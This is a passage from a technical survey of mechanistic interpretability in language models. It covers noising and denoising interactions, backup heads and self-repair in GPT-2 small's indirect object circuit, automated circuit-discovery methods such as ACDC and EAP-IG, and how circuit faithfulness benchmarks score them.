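Noising A sets it to 0 while B stays at 1. The output of the "either" circuit doesn't change, so A's noising effect is 0. Denoising A sets it to 1 while B stays at 0. This raises the output from 0 to 1, so A's denoising effect is 1. In the "both" circuit, A's noising effect is 1 and its denoising effect is 0. By symmetry, the same is true of B, so a researcher who only used noising would find nothing in the "either" circuit, and one who only used denoising would find nothing in the "both" circuit.

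The noising effect of A is Y(both) − Y(B only), and its denoising effect is Y(A only) − Y(neither). Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect gives the interaction:

interaction = Y(both) − Y(A only) − Y(B only) + Y(neither)

The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the "either" circuit and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the "both" circuit. If each part added ½ to the output, the interaction would be 0, and noising and denoising would give the same effect size for each part.

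### The indirect object circuit

The Mary and John task is the best-known case of parts replacing one another in a language model. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer with path patching, first finding the heads that write to the output directly, then the heads that influence those, and so on. Their circuit has 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role in the sentence about Mary and John |
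|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and record its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first, and so detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry this information to the last token and turn the name movers away from "John" |
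| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to a name and lower its score |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Mostly copy names once the name movers are gone |

Together the heads find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other. To check that the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues passed the model's early representation of a name through each head's output weights. For the name movers, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

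Some parts of this circuit combine almost additively. The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the position where the repeated name first appeared and one for the name itself. With both signals intact, the logit difference is 3.55. Reversing the position signal lowers it to −0.99, reversing the name signal lowers it to 1.77, and reversing both lowers it to −3.16. The interaction is therefore 3.55 − 1.77 + 0.99 − 3.16 = −0.39, which is small compared with the total change of 6.71.

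Each group contained several similar heads, so Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any copies. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching on the ablated model, they found that other heads were now writing the answer.

They labelled eight of these heads backup name movers, using a 2% effect as the cutoff, which they admit was arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one favours "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its score. Both negative name movers also did less harm after the ablation, and one began to help, so the backups were not solely responsible for the model's recovery.

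### Why later parts compensate

McGrath and colleagues called this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Wang and colleagues had suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But McGrath and colleagues found it in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout.

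In the examples examined in detail, ablating one attention layer made a single later attention layer contribute more to the answer. It also made late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lower it less. The later attention layer may be taking over the ablated layer's function, but the MLP layers subtract less only because there is less to subtract from. How much of the compensation came from each type of layer depended on the depth of the ablation. After an ablation at layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from MLP layers.

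In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the lost direct effect, so ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

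Part of this repair comes from the rescaling before the unembedding and needs no later head or MLP layer. Ablating a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the model divides it by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. If S is the size before the ablation and S′ the size after it, then for a head that affects nothing else

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δdirect effect

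If the logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this only a rough guide. Zero ablation can change the size of the stream especially strongly, which is another reason to avoid it or to hold the scale fixed during the experiment.

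They also found small sets of neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less of it after the ablation. The neurons differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

Rushing and Nanda speculate that many later heads supply whatever the prediction still lacks. This would explain why backup name movers also copy names on ordinary text without any ablation, and why they start copying when given the input that the name movers usually receive. But previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to have such replacements, so the idea can't apply to every head.

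#### Backups or counterweights

A single ablation can't distinguish a part that switches on after a loss from one that always responds in proportion to its input. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore weakened a signal by degrees. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried a little over half of the verdict. They moved these neurons from their normal value (λ = 1) towards their value for the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured how much another unit r contributed at each step. Their proposed law is a straight line:

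E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Of the 81 units tested, 68 had a slope γ_r reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which makes them counterweights that oppose the signal in the undisturbed model and oppose it less as the signal weakens. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the results at two values in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

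Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair in general is the release of counterweights that were already active. Their evidence supports this for the units they tested, but most of it comes from one task, and they chose the units because of their links to words such as "true" and "false". *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* suggests that at least one model has both counterweights and backups.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, from Pythia-410M one at a time. Backup heads contributed more and more, while heads that suppress copying lost nearly all their strength. When the researchers instead removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input to selected later heads, the suppressing heads' direct contribution rose, but the backup heads barely responded. The suppressing heads therefore seem to react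 to the missing output itself, and the backup heads to some other consequence of losing the retrieval heads.

Interaction can also distinguish a counterweight from a backup. If a counterweight always cancels 70% of a head's output, the head's measured effect is 30% of its direct effect under both noising and denoising, so the interaction is zero. A backup that switches on only when the head fails makes the noising effect small but leaves the denoising effect large, so the interaction is not zero.

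### How interaction distorts single-head scores

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this gap for every head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each clean prompt had a corrupted partner with three unrelated names. The two "parts" in the interaction formula are now one head and everything that bypasses it, including the residual stream and the other heads in its layer. Noising then measures

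noising effect = pure effect + interaction

where the pure effect is what denoising measures. These are the results for some of the circuit's heads, with layers and heads numbered from zero:

| Head | Group | Pure effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 |
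| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

Restoring L9H9 in the corrupted run raises the logit difference more than restoring any other head, but corrupting it in the clean run (noising) has little effect. L9H6 has the second-largest pure effect of all 144 heads but ranks 142nd by noising score. Keeping only the heads with the highest noising scores would discard L9H6, one of the three heads that write the answer.

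Ranking by the pure effect leaves out different heads. The duplicate token, previous token and induction heads act almost entirely through interaction. Restoring one of them in a prompt with no repeated name has little effect, because the heads that should use its output are missing the other inputs they depend on. Ranking by noising puts all nine of these heads in the top 26, while ranking by the pure effect puts only L5H5 there, at 19th.

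#### When interaction is large

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a limit on the size of the interaction:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × max ‖∇²Ψ‖

Here δ_M is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in what bypasses the head. Ψ is the function that the rest of the model computes from the sum of the head's output and the bypass, and ∇²Ψ contains its second derivatives, which measure how sharply it curves. The interaction is zero if either the head's output or the bypass doesn't change. It is also zero if Ψ is a straight-line function, however far apart the prompts are. If the output were instead the product of the two changes, changes of 2 and 3 would give an interaction of 6, but either change alone would have no effect.

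The bound suggests that noising and denoising should agree when the two prompts are very similar. The rank correlations between the two sets of head scores broadly follow this pattern:

| Task | Model | Change to the prompt | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular or plural verb | GPT-2 small | One word | 0.996 |
| Mary and John | GPT-2 small | Names swapped | 0.919 |
| Completing a range of years | GPT-2 small | Starting year replaced | 0.513 |
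| Mary and John | GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| Mary and John | GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names | 0.15 |
| Completing a range of years | GPT-2 XL | Starting year replaced | 0.10 |

A wholly linear counterweight couldn't produce L9H9's interaction of −2.281. But a curved response can look straight over a short enough distance, which may partly reconcile the results with the straight lines Ahmad and colleagues found, since their true and false statements differed in a single detail.

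Very similar prompts hide the heads that work through interaction, so using them doesn't solve the problem. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, all four induction heads drop out of the top 26 by noising. One of them, L5H5, ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names.

Interaction is also mostly absent from the artificial transformers that researchers often use to test circuit-finding methods. In 99 of 129 such models, all compiled from short programs, interaction was practically zero for every component and input pair. A method can therefore do well on these tests even if it can't handle parts that replace or depend on one another.

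### From single heads to groups

Even exact scores for every head don't determine the effect of ablating several together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues write the effect of ablating a set of parts as

joint effect = sum of the single noising effects + sum of the cross-interactions

with one cross-interaction for every subset of two or more parts. For a single pair, it is the joint effect minus the two separate effects. This reverses the sign of the earlier formula. In the "either" circuit, ablating A and B together has an effect of 1 and ablating each alone has none, so the cross-interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1. In the "both" circuit it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Redundant parts therefore have a positive cross-interaction, and parts that need each other a negative one.

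When GPT-2 small completes a range of years, for example, ablating one early MLP layer (MLP1) lowers the score by 0.374, and ablating the next one (MLP2) lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. This difference is the layers' cross-interaction, and it suggests that they partly do the same job.

The largest surprise came when Vaidyanathan and colleagues divided GPT-2 small's heads into the 26 in the indirect object circuit and the 118 outside it:

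| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The circuit's 26 heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating the circuit alone causes a fall of 4.75, and ablating only the other heads causes a fall of 1.44. If these effects added, ablating all the heads would cause a fall of 6.19, but the fall is 3.68. The cross-interaction is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, or −2.52 using unrounded values. Ablating all the heads did less damage than ablating the circuit alone in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

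The model's normal logit difference on this task is about 3.56. Ablating every head leaves it with almost no preference between the names, while ablating only the circuit makes it favour the wrong name. The other 118 heads add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact but reduce it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated. No single score for these heads could describe both effects, and a researcher who ablated only the circuit would wrongly attribute the reduction caused by the remaining heads to the circuit's absence.

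### Limiting the search

A set of n parts has 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible cross-interactions. Three parts have four, ten have 1,013, and the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million. Nobody can test them all in a network of realistic size, so researchers have to choose which combinations to try.

#### Functional groups

Treating each of the circuit's seven groups as one part reduces the number of combinations from 67 million to 120. Wang and colleagues found the backups this way, but they first had to know which heads did the same job. They also tested how well the groups covered the circuit by comparing the effects of removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. Removing random sets or whole groups produced only small differences. A greedy search, which built each set one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible, found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the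 original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation, so testing only combinations chosen by function can miss some of the most damaging ones.

#### Pairwise tests

The circuit's 26 heads form only 325 pairs. In GPT-2 small, each of the four S-inhibition heads has a negative cross-interaction with each of the nine duplicate token, previous token and induction heads. This fits the account in which the S-inhibition heads need information from those nine.

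The results for the backup heads are less consistent. L10H2 becomes more useful when the name movers are removed, with its noising effect rising from 0.05 to 0.31. But three of the four backups that most resemble name movers, including L10H10, have about the same effect with or without the name movers, even though they interact negatively with the rest of the model. A negative interaction alone therefore does not show that a head backs up the name movers. Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their direct effects and used a different kind of ablation, which may explain part of the disagreement.

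A positive cross-interaction also doesn't always mean redundancy. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the S-inhibition head L8H6, the negative name mover L10H7 did half as much harm, its noising effect rising from −1.25 to −0.62. This increase gives the pair a positive cross-interaction, though the two heads have different functions.

Pairwise tests can also miss larger sets of parts that can replace one another. If any one of three parts is enough to produce the answer, ablating one or two of them doesn't change it, so researchers have to ablate all three to detect their role.

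#### Ablating a known part first

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for heads that act as backups for a particular set of heads. They measure the effect of ablating each other head twice, once in the intact model and once with the set removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. When the set contains three heads, the change in a candidate's effect is the exact sum of seven interactions: three with one removed head, three with two and one with all three. The method gets this sum without measuring each interaction separately, but positive and negative interactions can cancel. Scoring the other 141 heads in GPT-2 small takes 284 evaluations.

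Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup head and a head that does nothing can get identical scores from the intact model. On the Mary and John task, they measured how often a known backup ranked above another head, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their method reached 0.941, while the best score from the intact model reached 0.665. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the result fell to about 0.40, so the ranking doesn't just reflect general damage.

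Researchers also held the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs while removing the name movers, to prevent those eight from compensating. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held random heads instead. The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied case. Across 12 tests covering four kinds of mechanism, the method's rankings had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with independently measured compensation. The researcher must also already know which parts to remove first.

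#### Averaging over combinations

Neuron Shapley, which Gong and colleagues mention as related work, averages a neuron's effect over many combinations of the other neurons. It uses the Shapley value from game theory, which can be computed by adding the parts in every possible order and averaging what each contributes when it is added. In the "either" circuit, the first part added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, while in the "both" circuit the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Each part therefore averages ½ in each circuit. Averaging gives credit to parts that noising or denoising would miss, and sampling only some of the orders reduces the computation. But because the two circuits get identical scores, the average can't show whether the parts replace or depend on each other.

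### The case for reporting interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report interaction instead of trying to remove it. Accounting for it completely would require a search over combinations that takes too much computation for current models, and ranking by the pure effect or using nearly identical prompts discards real mechanisms. A large interaction is also a sign that a head's measured importance depends on the prompt and on the state of other heads. They compare this with an epidemiological study in which a single average would have hidden that alcohol seemed to promote infection with a stomach bacterium in younger people and prevent it in older ones.

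Reporting the interaction takes little work. It is the difference between the noising and denoising effects, so a paper that gives both already contains it. Calculating it for one head requires the outputs of two undisturbed runs, one noising run and one denoising run, and the same two undisturbed runs can be used for every head.

The sign of an interaction is not enough to tell whether a component helps or hurts the model. Induction heads, which help it, and negative name movers, which hurt it, both have a positive interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret the signs because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do, and they warn that the signs may have no clear meaning where many components share a function. Averages can also hide large differences between prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompt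 pairs was larger than the magnitude of its average.

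## Searching for a circuit and scoring it

Ranking components by their separate effects doesn't show which set of them produces a behaviour, so researchers also need a way to search over sets. Wang and colleagues found the indirect object circuit through a long series of manual experiments. Automated searches usually treat the model as a graph, in which each edge carries one component's output to the input of a later component. The graph for GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and any subset of them is a candidate circuit. The methods differ in how they measure an edge's importance, which affects the circuits they return.

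### Pruning one edge at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned the manual procedure into an algorithm called ACDC. It needs clean prompts, their corrupted partners and a threshold τ:

1. Start with the full graph and order the components from the output back to the input.
2. At each component, take one incoming edge and give it its corrupted activation.
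3. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced graph.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Repeat this for the component's other incoming edges, then move on to the next component.

When GPT-2 small completes a range of years, ACDC keeps 68 of about 32,000 edges. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

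ACDC tests each edge with the previously removed edges still missing, which partly solves the problem of redundancy. In the "either" circuit, where A or B alone is enough, removing A makes B essential, so ACDC keeps B. Noising each part separately in the intact model would discard both. But which part ACDC keeps depends on the order of testing, and the finished circuit doesn't show that the other existed. Small losses can also accumulate. If τ is 0.01, removing 100 edges that each raise the divergence by 0.009 raises it by 0.9 in total, although every removal passed the test. ACDC is also slow, because it runs the model at least once per edge on every prompt.

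### Estimating the effects from gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these runs with an estimate. A gradient measures how quickly the loss changes when an activation changes slightly. Multiplying it by the whole difference between the clean and corrupted activations approximates the effect of patching. For an edge from component u to component v,

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u)ᵀ ∇_v L

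where z_u and z′_u are u's clean and corrupted outputs, and ∇_v L is the gradient of the loss L with respect to v's input on the clean prompt. The loss is usually the negative of the logit difference. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all the edges, and the researcher keeps the highest.

The estimate is exact only if the loss is a linear function of the edge's activation. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared the estimate with real patching in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The two sets of scores agreed only weakly, with an R² of 0.27, and EAP tended to overestimate the effects by about a factor of two. EAP still recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, perhaps because the important edges can rank near the top even when most scores are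 wrong. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept gave better results than EAP alone.

EAP fails where the gradient is zero. Suppose the output is y = min(a, 1), and the input a is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting a lowers y from 1 to 0, but EAP gives a score of zero because y is flat around a = 2. If the metric is the KL divergence from the undisturbed model, every edge scores zero, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed and its gradient there is zero.

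Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduced this problem by averaging the gradient over m points between the corrupted and clean inputs, a technique called integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, computes

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u)ᵀ (1/m) Σ_k ∇_v L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), for k = 1 to m

where z and z′ are the clean and corrupted input embeddings. They use m = 5, so the method takes about five times as long as EAP. In the example, the five points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slope is 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest, so the estimated change is −2 × 0.4 = −0.8, close to the true value of −1.

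The improvement was largest on subject–verb agreement. EAP gave low scores to the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, which the model needs for this task. EAP's circuits had no faithfulness until they contained about 1,000 edges. But on the Mary and John task, circuits from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when scored by logit difference, while circuits from exact patching soon passed 0.8.

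Researchers can also estimate where the approximation is likely to fail. If a patch changes an activation by δ, the leading error is ½ δᵀHδ, where H contains the second derivatives of the output measure. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that this curvature comes mainly from the rest of the network. It was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the patched component, and almost uncorrelated with it. They flag a component when

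|δᵀHδ| / (2 × |estimate|)

is large. If the estimate is 0.4 and δᵀHδ is −0.6, the ratio is 0.75, and adding the correction reduces the estimate to 0.1. One correction costs about three times as much as a backward pass, so they correct only the flagged components. Splitting the correction into five steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. In the flat example above, a single correction would not help, because the curvature at a = 2 is also zero.

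To find sparse feature circuits, Samuel Marks and colleagues apply the same estimates to features from sparse autoencoders, with error terms as extra nodes. This gives a more detailed circuit, but the researcher needs an autoencoder for every place in the model that the circuit covers. Their version of integrated gradients varies the activations of one layer at a time, so the number of passes grows with both the number of steps and the number of layers. For example, five steps in a 12-layer model take about 60 passes.

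### Learning which parts to keep

Gradient methods score each edge separately. A learned mask instead selects edges together. Every edge e gets a number m_e between 0 and 1, which sets how much of its clean activation it keeps:

z_e = m_e z_e(clean) + (1 − m_e) z_e(corrupted)

Training adjusts these numbers to minimise D(P_model ‖ P_masked) + λ Σ m_e. The first term keeps the masked model's predictions close to the original model's, and the second pushes the numbers towards zero. Rounding each number to 0 or 1 gives the circuit.

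Rounding can stop a mask from preserving the output. If three edges feed an output of min(1, A + B + C) and each is worth 1, mask values of one third preserve the output, but rounding removes all three edges. The penalty also favours dropping backups, since keeping both parts of the "either" circuit is penalised more than keeping one. Training can need a lot of memory, and the results vary by task. *IBCircuit* (2026), which learns a mask with an objective from information theory, recovered the known indirect object circuit better than the methods it was compared with, but did worse than ACDC on ranges of years.

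*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) introduces JuntaLearner, which searches for sets of heads whose removal does the most damage. At each step it draws several sets at random, favouring heads that have done well so far, and patches each whole set with corrupted activations. It then uses gradients to adjust the heads' chances of selection. The sets start large, to reveal effects that appear only when several heads are missing, and shrink during training to separate the important heads from the others.

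The method can also hold some later heads at their clean values so they cannot compensate. In the indirect object circuit, this raised the joint noising effect of the name movers from 0.14 to 1.16 and lowered the effect of their backups from 0.74 to 0.60. But holding every eligible head fixed made the circuits worse in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it made them more specific to their tasks but less faithful.

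The compute needed for a training step doesn't depend on the number of candidate heads. On Llama-3.1-8B, training took at most 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head separately. On the two smaller models, separate patching was two to eight times faster than training.

### Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition needs neither gradients nor training. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, split a head's output into β, its deviation from an average over many prompts, and γ, the average itself. They carry both parts forward through the network. A linear layer W sends β to Wβ and γ to Wγ, and shares its constant term between them in proportion to their sizes. The relevance of a source head s to a set of later heads T is

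R(s, T) = Σ_t ‖β_t‖₁ / ‖γ_t‖₁, for t in T

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. The search starts at the output, selects the most relevant heads, then looks for the heads most relevant to those. It also removes any head whose removal improves the circuit's performance.

This took seconds on tasks where ACDC often took hours. The equations depend on a convention about interactions, although Hsu and colleagues describe them as free of approximation. Where attention multiplies two quantities, the method counts only β₁β₂ as relevant and puts every mixed term into γ. If the quantities are 2 + 1 and 3 + 1, with β first, the product is 12 and the method assigns 6 to the relevant part. Ablating both relevant parts would leave 1 × 1 = 1, a fall of 11. The relevance score therefore differs from the effect of an ablation. It also doesn't distinguish heads that help from heads that hurt.

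| Method | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | At least one run per edge | The result depends on the order of removal |
| EAP | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Flat or curved responses distort the estimates |
| EAP-IG | About five times EAP | It still scores edges separately |
| Learned mask | A training run, often with high memory use | The sparsity penalty removes backups |
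| Contextual decomposition | Seconds in small models | Interactions count as irrelevant |

### Three requirements for a circuit

Let M be the full model, C a proposed circuit and m(C) the average logit difference when everything outside C is ablated. The empty circuit ∅ has everything ablated. Then

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A circuit is *complete* if it responds to damage as the full model does. Wang and colleagues remove the same parts K from both and require the difference to stay small for every choice of K:

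incompleteness = max |m(C∖K) − m(M∖K)|, over all K ⊆ C

A circuit is *minimal* if every part v matters in at least one situation, even if only after other parts have gone. The following score should therefore be large for each v:

minimality of v = max |m(C∖K) − m(C∖(K ∪ {v}))|, over all K ⊆ C∖{v}

The "either" circuit shows how these can disagree. Suppose the full model consists of A, B and a third part, D, that does nothing:

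| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness | Incompleteness | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| A, B and D | 1 | 0 | No, because D never matters |

Removing A makes the first circuit output 0, but the full model still outputs 1 because of B. In the second circuit, A passes the minimality test because removing it changes the output once B is gone.

A circuit can meet all three requirements and still omit parts with real effects. If A adds 2 to the output, B adds 1 and E subtracts 1, the full model outputs 2. A circuit containing only A also outputs 2, so its faithfulness is 1. Removing A leaves both the circuit and the model with an output of 0, so the circuit is complete, and it is also minimal. But ablating B in the full model halves the output. The completeness test doesn't detect B and E because it removes only parts of the proposed circuit.

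Testing completeness exactly is impractical for most circuits, because they have too many subsets. Many studies therefore report only faithfulness. A cheaper additional test is to ablate the circuit itself and leave the rest of the model intact. *Slaying the Hydra* calls the result "kill":

kill = [m(M) − m(M∖C)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A alone in the "either" circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a kill score of 0. Damaging parts that every task needs can also produce a high kill score, so the study subtracts the average damage to other tasks. In Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill score for four of five tasks, but its corrected score was negative for three.

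### How hard the search can be

Finding the smallest faithful circuit is difficult even with exact measurements. In 2024, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of circuit search are intractable in the worst case, and that several are intractable even when an approximate answer is acceptable.

We can see why by building a network with a set of checks. Each check passes if at least one of the components connected to it is active, and the output is 1 only if every check passes. A few ReLU units can compute this. The smallest faithful circuit is then the smallest group of components that together connect to every check. Finding it is the set cover problem. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can solve this problem in every case, or even always come much closer than a factor of ln n to the smallest solution, where n is the number of checks.

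In the same construction, pruning can also return a circuit 100 times larger than necessary. Suppose one component covers all 100 checks and 100 others each cover a different one. If the search removes the first component before any of the others, those 100 all become essential.

These results concern the hardest possible networks, and nobody has shown that trained language models are among them. Researchers can still test a particular circuit with one run per prompt. They can also answer some weaker questions quickly. For example, if they ablate the edges of GPT-2 small in any fixed order, there must be a point where one more ablation makes the circuit unfaithful, and a binary search can find such a point in about 15 tests. But a fast search on a large model gives them no grounds for calling the result the smallest circuit.

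### Tests with planted circuits

Early studies scored a search by how much its circuit overlapped with one that people had found by hand. The hand-found circuits may be wrong, and overlap is a poor guide to function. Hanna and colleagues compared GPT-2 small's circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category, such as "gems" for "diamonds". Of the components in either circuit, 58% were in both. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit had only 0.2 on the category task.

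Researchers can avoid relying on human judgement by building a model whose circuit they already know. Tracr compiles short programs into transformers. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC recovered two Tracr circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it used activations from corrupted inputs. InterpBench instead trains models to carry out a known circuit, so that their weights look more like those of ordinary models.

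For the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on the Mary and John task. They measured how often a randomly chosen edge from the circuit scored above a randomly chosen edge outside it. A version of EAP-IG that interpolates activations reached 0.81, and ordinary EAP reached 0.73. Exact patching of every edge reached only 0.28, below the 0.44 for random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts for this slow method, and that the effects of patching edges separately may poorly predict the effect of patching them together.

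Many planted circuits are probably easier than real ones, because most of the Tracr programs in InterpBench have practically no interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that Tracr stores each variable along its own directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Effects therefore usually add up. Even in the programs with some interaction, it is zero for nearly half of the component and input pairs where patching has an effect. This matters for methods that learn from planted circuits. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), for example, trains a network to predict which edges belong to a circuit, but this method has not yet been tried on large real models.

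### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

For ordinary models, where nobody knows the true circuit, MIB scores a method by the faithfulness of its circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share k of the edges, the two summary scores are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher the better a circuit does the task, even when it outperforms the full model. CMD, the circuit–model distance, increases with any departure from the full model's performance, so lower is better. A method whose circuits all have a faithfulness of 1.5 therefore scores well on CPR (1.5) but poorly on CMD (0.5).

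The benchmark covers the Mary and John task, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question in four models. These are some of the CMD scores:

| Method | Mary and John, GPT-2 small | Mary and John, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
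| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

EAP-IG with interpolated inputs did best on average across all the tasks and both scores. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, recommends EAP-IG as the default. Selecting whole components did much worse, partly because MIB counts all of a component's outgoing edges as part of it.

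Later methods improved on these scores, though not on every task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the benchmark. Averaging the scores from three versions of EAP and a learned mask raised the CPR for GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task from 1.85 to 2.43, but left the CMD at 0.03. Another team resampled the prompts and discarded edges whose effect was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. This and two changes to how the team selected edges gave some of the best CMD scores, but the CMD for Llama-3.1 on multiple-choice questions was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

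The latest results depend even more on the summary score. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduced MAttr, a learned method that ablates what lies outside the circuit during training. On eight tasks in an extended version of the benchmark, its CPR ranged from 4.0 to 8.3, meaning that its circuits favoured the right answer several times as strongly as the full model did. On 12 combinations of model and task from MIB, *Slaying the Hydra* found that MAttr had the higher CPR, but JuntaLearner had the lower CMD, averaging about 0.24 compared with 0.92 for MAttr. JuntaLearner's circuits are therefore better for explaining the model's own behaviour.

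JuntaLearner's advantage over exact patching of single heads is small. In the main experiments, on 15 combinations of model and task, its default settings scored 0.65 on kill, 0.59 on faithfulness and 0.48 after subtracting damage to other tasks. Ranking heads by their exact noising effects scored 0.64, 0.59 and 0.47. Ranking them by the size of these effects, ignoring sign, lowered the scores to 0.56, 0.50 and 0.40, a much larger difference than that between the two methods.

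### How fragile the scores are

A faithfulness score depends on how the circuit is tested as well as on the circuit itself. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Joseph Miller and colleagues found that seemingly minor changes to the ablation could alter the score considerably, and argued that the ablation partly defines the task. In MIB, choosing edges by their estimated effect under mean ablation instead of patching raised EAP's CMD on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small from 0.03 to 0.29. This is partly because MIB also scores circuits by patching, which favours methods that use patching to search.

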